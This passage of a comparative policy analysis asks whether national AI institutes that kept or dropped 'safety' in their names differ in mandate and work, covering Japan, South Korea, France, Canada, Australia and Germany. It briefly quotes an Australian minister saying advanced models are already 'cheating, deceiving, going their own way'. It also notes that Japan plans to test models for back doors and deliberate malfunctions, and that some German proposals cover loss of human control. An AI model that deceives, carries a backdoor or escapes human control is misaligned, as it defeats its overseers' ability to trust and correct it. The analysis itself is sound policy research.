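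| European Union | European AI Office | Early 2024 | Enforces rules for general-purpose models, promotes AI |
| Kenya | Government office, no separate institute | In the network since November 2024 | Takes part in joint tests |

Some differences don't show in the English names. The French name of Canada's institute, *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, uses the same word for security, *sécurité*, as the name of France's institute. The Canadian institute's English initials are CAISI, so for over a year the American centre shared an abbreviation with a body that had kept "safety" in its name. Japan spells out the English words "AI Safety Institute" in Japanese script.

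In 2026, the only new name connected with these six institutes was that of the agency that houses Japan's. It was the Information-technology Promotion Agency in March, but in a July presentation the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) called it the "Innovation Platform Agency", which has the same initials. One of the presentation's lists still uses the old name. The institute's own name did not change.

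### Japan changed the work and kept the name

Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) treated the British and American renamings as real changes of focus. Its April draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), described the British institute as shifting from safety to security and the American centre as turning to competitiveness and national security. The plan proposed similar changes for the Japanese institute, but no new name.

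The institute's purpose became making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Cabinet Office gave it three missions: spreading trustworthy AI products, making Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and preventing AI from endangering lives, property or national security. By May the institute's executive director, Murakami, was presenting these as its own aims in *JAI-Trust* (2026). According to a Cabinet Office funding summary, the institute's new guides and tests are meant to increase private investment in AI.

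The institute had 31 staff, some of them part-time, and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year. The next year's supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times as much. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200 people, the size of the British institute. She cited growing anxiety about AI *safety* and told them to take every precaution over AI *security*. The Cabinet Office's timetable is for 60 people within a year and 100 within three.

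The new programme includes new security work. According to the plan, the institute had never examined models for back doors or deliberate malfunctions. It is now to build its own testing facilities and check whether new models could help with serious misuse, including making chemical and biological weapons. In March the institute had six teams, including one for security. By July it had three, and one was still for security.

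Japan's institute nevertheless has a broader remit on bias than its British counterpart. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, and counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. The Cabinet Office also wants the institute to help investigate deepfakes and discrimination in hiring and education. Japan has thus kept both the word "safety" and the subject of bias, which Britain ruled out as a focus when it dropped the word. This is what one would expect if names follow mandates.

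The institute has achieved much less than its remit covers. The Cabinet Office concluded that a lack of people and money had limited the institute to producing guides for companies. The institute had published a free evaluation tool in September 2025, but the Cabinet Office pointed out that outside firms, including NEC, had developed it. One of the institute's main publications of March 2026 was a pair of guides for companies appointing a chief AI officer, meant to help them balance returns on investment against responsible use. Testing recruitment software for fairness takes much more work than including fairness in a definition, and the institute did not have the staff to do it.

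Promotion was not entirely new either. The institute had always been part of an agency for promoting information technology, and the government's 2024 strategy paired AI safety with innovation. But a new purpose and a budget 23 times larger are a considerable change. If Japan had also adopted a name like "AI Security and Innovation Institute", observers would probably have treated the name as the announcement of that change. Japan's case shows that a government can redirect such a body without renaming it, so an unchanged name is weak evidence that the body's work hasn't changed.

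### South Korea kept the name and most of the work

South Korea's institute comes closest to keeping "safety" in its name while offering the sort of reassurance that others have looked for in the British and American renamings. It opened in November 2024 as part of a state electronics research institute. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the launch that it was not a regulator and would not hold back Korean companies abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

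The name is also in Korean law. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, shows that the original act of January 2025 provided for a safety institute. Parliament passed it shortly before Britain dropped the word, when keeping it was an easy choice. Article 12 is still headed "AI Safety Institute" in the version listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which dates from 20 January 2026, after both renamings. A Korean minister could not change that heading by press release, as Peter Kyle and Howard Lutnick changed the names of the British and American institutes.

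Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists duties that include identifying and classifying risks, evaluating AI systems, basic research, and responding to AI risks in national security. The institute's publications are similarly mixed. Korea AI Safety Institute's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026) announced the fourth in a series of forecasts based on news coverage. Researchers measured which terms were most central to three months of reporting, and "governance" ranked first on all three measures. Experts then developed possible scenarios, including one centred on the long-term behaviour of AI agents. This work is closer to policy research than to the model tests the British institute became known for.

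The Korea AI Safety Institute also works on national security, and evidently saw no need to change its name to do so. Its *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) describes a four-day exchange in January on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, attended by about 30 of the institute's researchers and 11 Americans. Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*) and national security (*anbo*), and the headline uses the first in the institute's name and the second for the meeting's subject.

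The emphasis may still be shifting. In October 2025 Kim said that safety institutes around the world were moving their focus from theoretical threats posed by the models themselves to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He expected a sharp increase in funding for 2026 and planned to expand testing. If his own institute is part of this trend, it has kept its name while making a milder version of the change that Britain announced when it renamed its institute.

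### Working with Washington under the old name

The exchange in South Korea matters for the reassurance view. The US State Department organised it, and the guests included staff from two American national laboratories and from the American centre, then called CAISI. They spent four days at South Korea's AI Safety Institute, seven months after the US government had dropped "safety" from the American centre's name. Japan's Cabinet Office also records American agreements with Japan and South Korea that cover the development of industry standards.

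The name did not deter private American partners either. In October 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's institute on sharing information about evaluations and developing tools for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi in Tokyo the same day.

Japan and South Korea depend on American goodwill at least as much as Britain does, since both rely on the United States for their defence. If Washington's dislike of "safety" had been strong enough to endanger cooperation, they would have had good reason to drop the word too. But they may have had less to lose. Neither had Britain's early access to the most capable American models, and any administration could easily support an exchange about nuclear and biological threats. The evidence therefore suggests that cooperation in general did not require a new name, but it does not show whether British ministers thought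 one would help protect something more valuable, such as early access to models.

South Korea's director also said that the network's members adopted the new name after calls led by Britain to move away from the old one (Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). That makes it less likely that the United States directly requested the change. Several members then kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes. In October 2026 the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, on subjects including tests of models that handle images as well as text (Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

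Canada used both words in an agreement with the UK that month. The British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute to sharing information on the most advanced models. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work on "societal resilience" and technical standards. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) also uses "security" in its headline. The difference between the institutes' names does not seem to have been an obstacle for either government. The British institute's home page still refers to making AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

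Canada's institute kept "safety" in its name, but safety has not stayed at the centre of Canadian policy. *Quels avantages ou risques en matière de sécurité avec l'IA* (2026), a collection of expert views on national security from Réseau d'analyse stratégique, describes the new AI strategy Canada published in June 2026 as focusing largely on the economic benefits of adopting AI.

### INESIA and the French word *sécurité*

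France announced its *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Britain dropped "safety". The pairing of evaluation and security in its name looks like an early example of the vocabulary that Britain and the network later adopted.

The resemblance is partly due to translation, because French speakers, like German speakers, commonly use one word for both safety and security. A French official who wanted to call the new body a safety institute and add "evaluation" could have chosen exactly this name. France therefore did not necessarily reject the idea of safety, even though INESIA never used the English word.

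Two parts of government steer INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for businesses. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. They were to study risks to national security, help regulators apply the law, and evaluate AI models' performance and reliability, the latter being a safety subject in the strict sense.

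The SGDSN's involvement gives security a strong place in the French arrangement. In 2025 Clara Chappaz, then France's AI minister, told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that the SGDSN and ANSSI were among the bodies working on France's response to digital threats. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026) records the SGDSN's director for technological affairs giving evidence to the same committee in a series on hybrid warfare. France put a defence body in charge from the start, whereas Britain announced new links with its defence laboratory when it renamed its institute.

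INESIA has no separate legal status, so most of its work takes place inside agencies with their own names and budgets. Its contributions to the network are easier to identify. It took part in the joint test of AI agents and wrote the advice for evaluators with little money, both of which are evaluation work.

INESIA's name describes its work fairly well, and France chose it before JD Vance's speech in Paris. This supports the view that "evaluation" and "security" can simply be good descriptions. It does not establish why Britain changed an existing name, because renaming a body is a different decision from naming a new one.

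### Institutes named after February 2025

Australia is the clearest case of a government choosing "safety" after Britain and the United States had dropped it. Digital Policy Alert dates the announcement to 25 November 2025, nine months after the British renaming. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, explained in an interview published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that Australia had signed up to the commitment in Seoul in May 2024 and that doing so was in its own interest. The Seoul summit had used the term "AI safety", and Australia kept it when acting on that commitment.

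Information Age reported that the Australian institute would monitor risks, help ensure companies obeyed Australian law, and advise on where the law needed updating. Papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) divide the monitoring into "upstream risk", which arises in the models themselves, and "downstream harm", which people suffer when others use those models. The department expected to begin its own tests of the most advanced models by 30 April 2026.

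By July the public emphasis was on testing. Weatherall's *Red warning light* (2026) reported that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, called the institute "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". "Safety" is the better word for these problems. Weatherall doubted whether the government's plans were ambitious enough. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* proposed spending up to A$100 million a year on the institute, about 0.014% of the federal budget, arguing partly that this would build an industry.

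Germany's choice is harder to classify because the German word *Sicherheit* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the "S" in the body's abbreviation, DE-AISI, can stand for either. Germany's National Security Council decided to create the body on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) includes both words in the English name. Wählisch (2026) uses only "security" in the title *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* but later calls the body an "AI safety institute".

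Germany's DE-AISI began as a small "nucleus" in which the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) handles security and the Federal Network Agency handles safety. Pralle and colleagues say the council's decision seemed to concern mainly cybersecurity, while later announcements promised a broader institute that would also assess AI's opportunities. Some proposals for the institute's permanent form include weapons risks and loss of human control. Like Australia, Germany is carrying out a commitment made in Seoul, according to Pralle and colleagues.

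Both governments were acting on the same 2024 commitment, so their names are weaker evidence of a fresh choice of "safety" than the dates suggest. The names do show that American allies still found the word acceptable in late 2025 and, in Germany's case, that it was at least compatible with a decision by a national security council.

### How much the comparison can bear

The remits of the Japanese and Australian bodies support the idea that a body with "safety" in its name has a broader mandate, since both include harms that Britain excluded or the American centre never listed. The evidence from the bodies' actual work is much weaker, and a small change in how one classifies a body can alter the result.

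Six institutes kept "safety" in their names and two bodies dropped it. Suppose that only the two that dropped it have narrow programmes. If names had nothing to do with breadth, this would happen by chance once in 28 times, because there are 28 ways to choose two bodies from eight. If Japan's programme is also judged narrow, based on the Cabinet Office's criticisms, the chance that the narrow group includes both renamed bodies rises to about one in nine, or six of the 56 possible groups of three. One disputed judgement therefore makes fairly strong evidence much weaker. Both calculations also treat the bodies as independent, although their governments copy one another and signed the same documents.

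The renamed bodies also do a different type of work. Japan's Cabinet Office sorts foreign institutes into three types: Britain and the United States build up the government's own ability to test models; Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely more on research communities and practical guidance; and the European Union and France work through law and market rules. By this classification, the British and American bodies, which dropped "safety" from their names, are the two that do the most testing themselves. Their ministers may have had more reason to think about weapons and cyberattacks because their staff were finding abilities relevant to both in unreleased models. If so, the type of work could explain both the new names and the focus on security.

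The European AI Office is especially hard to compare with the other bodies because it has legal powers. It enforces the EU's AI Act, so it must deal with whatever the law covers, whether or not its staff would call the subject safety. Its name includes neither "safety" nor "security", but when the Commission organised the office in 2024, it called one of the units "AI Safety".

A body's parent ministry may be a better guide to its work than its name. A Japanese institute that produces guides for business sits within an agency for promoting information technology, and a defence secretariat helps to steer a French one that studies threats to national security. The pattern is far from perfect, because Britain's institute belongs to a science ministry but has become the best known for its cyber tests. Still, a ministry controls budgets and appointments, which seem more likely than a name to shape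 a programme.

Events have also pushed all these governments in the same direction. Wählisch writes that Germany's planned institute gained wider attention during a debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the country's banks. *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a response to the same model by France's advisory Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes reactions ranging from panic to denial. A safety institute that did more cyber work after April 2026 may have been responding to Mythos, as a security institute would, and their programmes would become more alike for reasons unrelated to their names.

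Even staff numbers are uncertain. Japan's Cabinet Office, using information from 2024, put the American centre's staff at about 30, while a report published a week earlier by Japan's institute put it at about 60. The institute's count of its own staff, roughly 30, includes part-time workers. Spending per subject would measure breadth better than the number of topics in a mandate, but it would require a common way of counting people who divide their time between safety, security and the promotion of AI.
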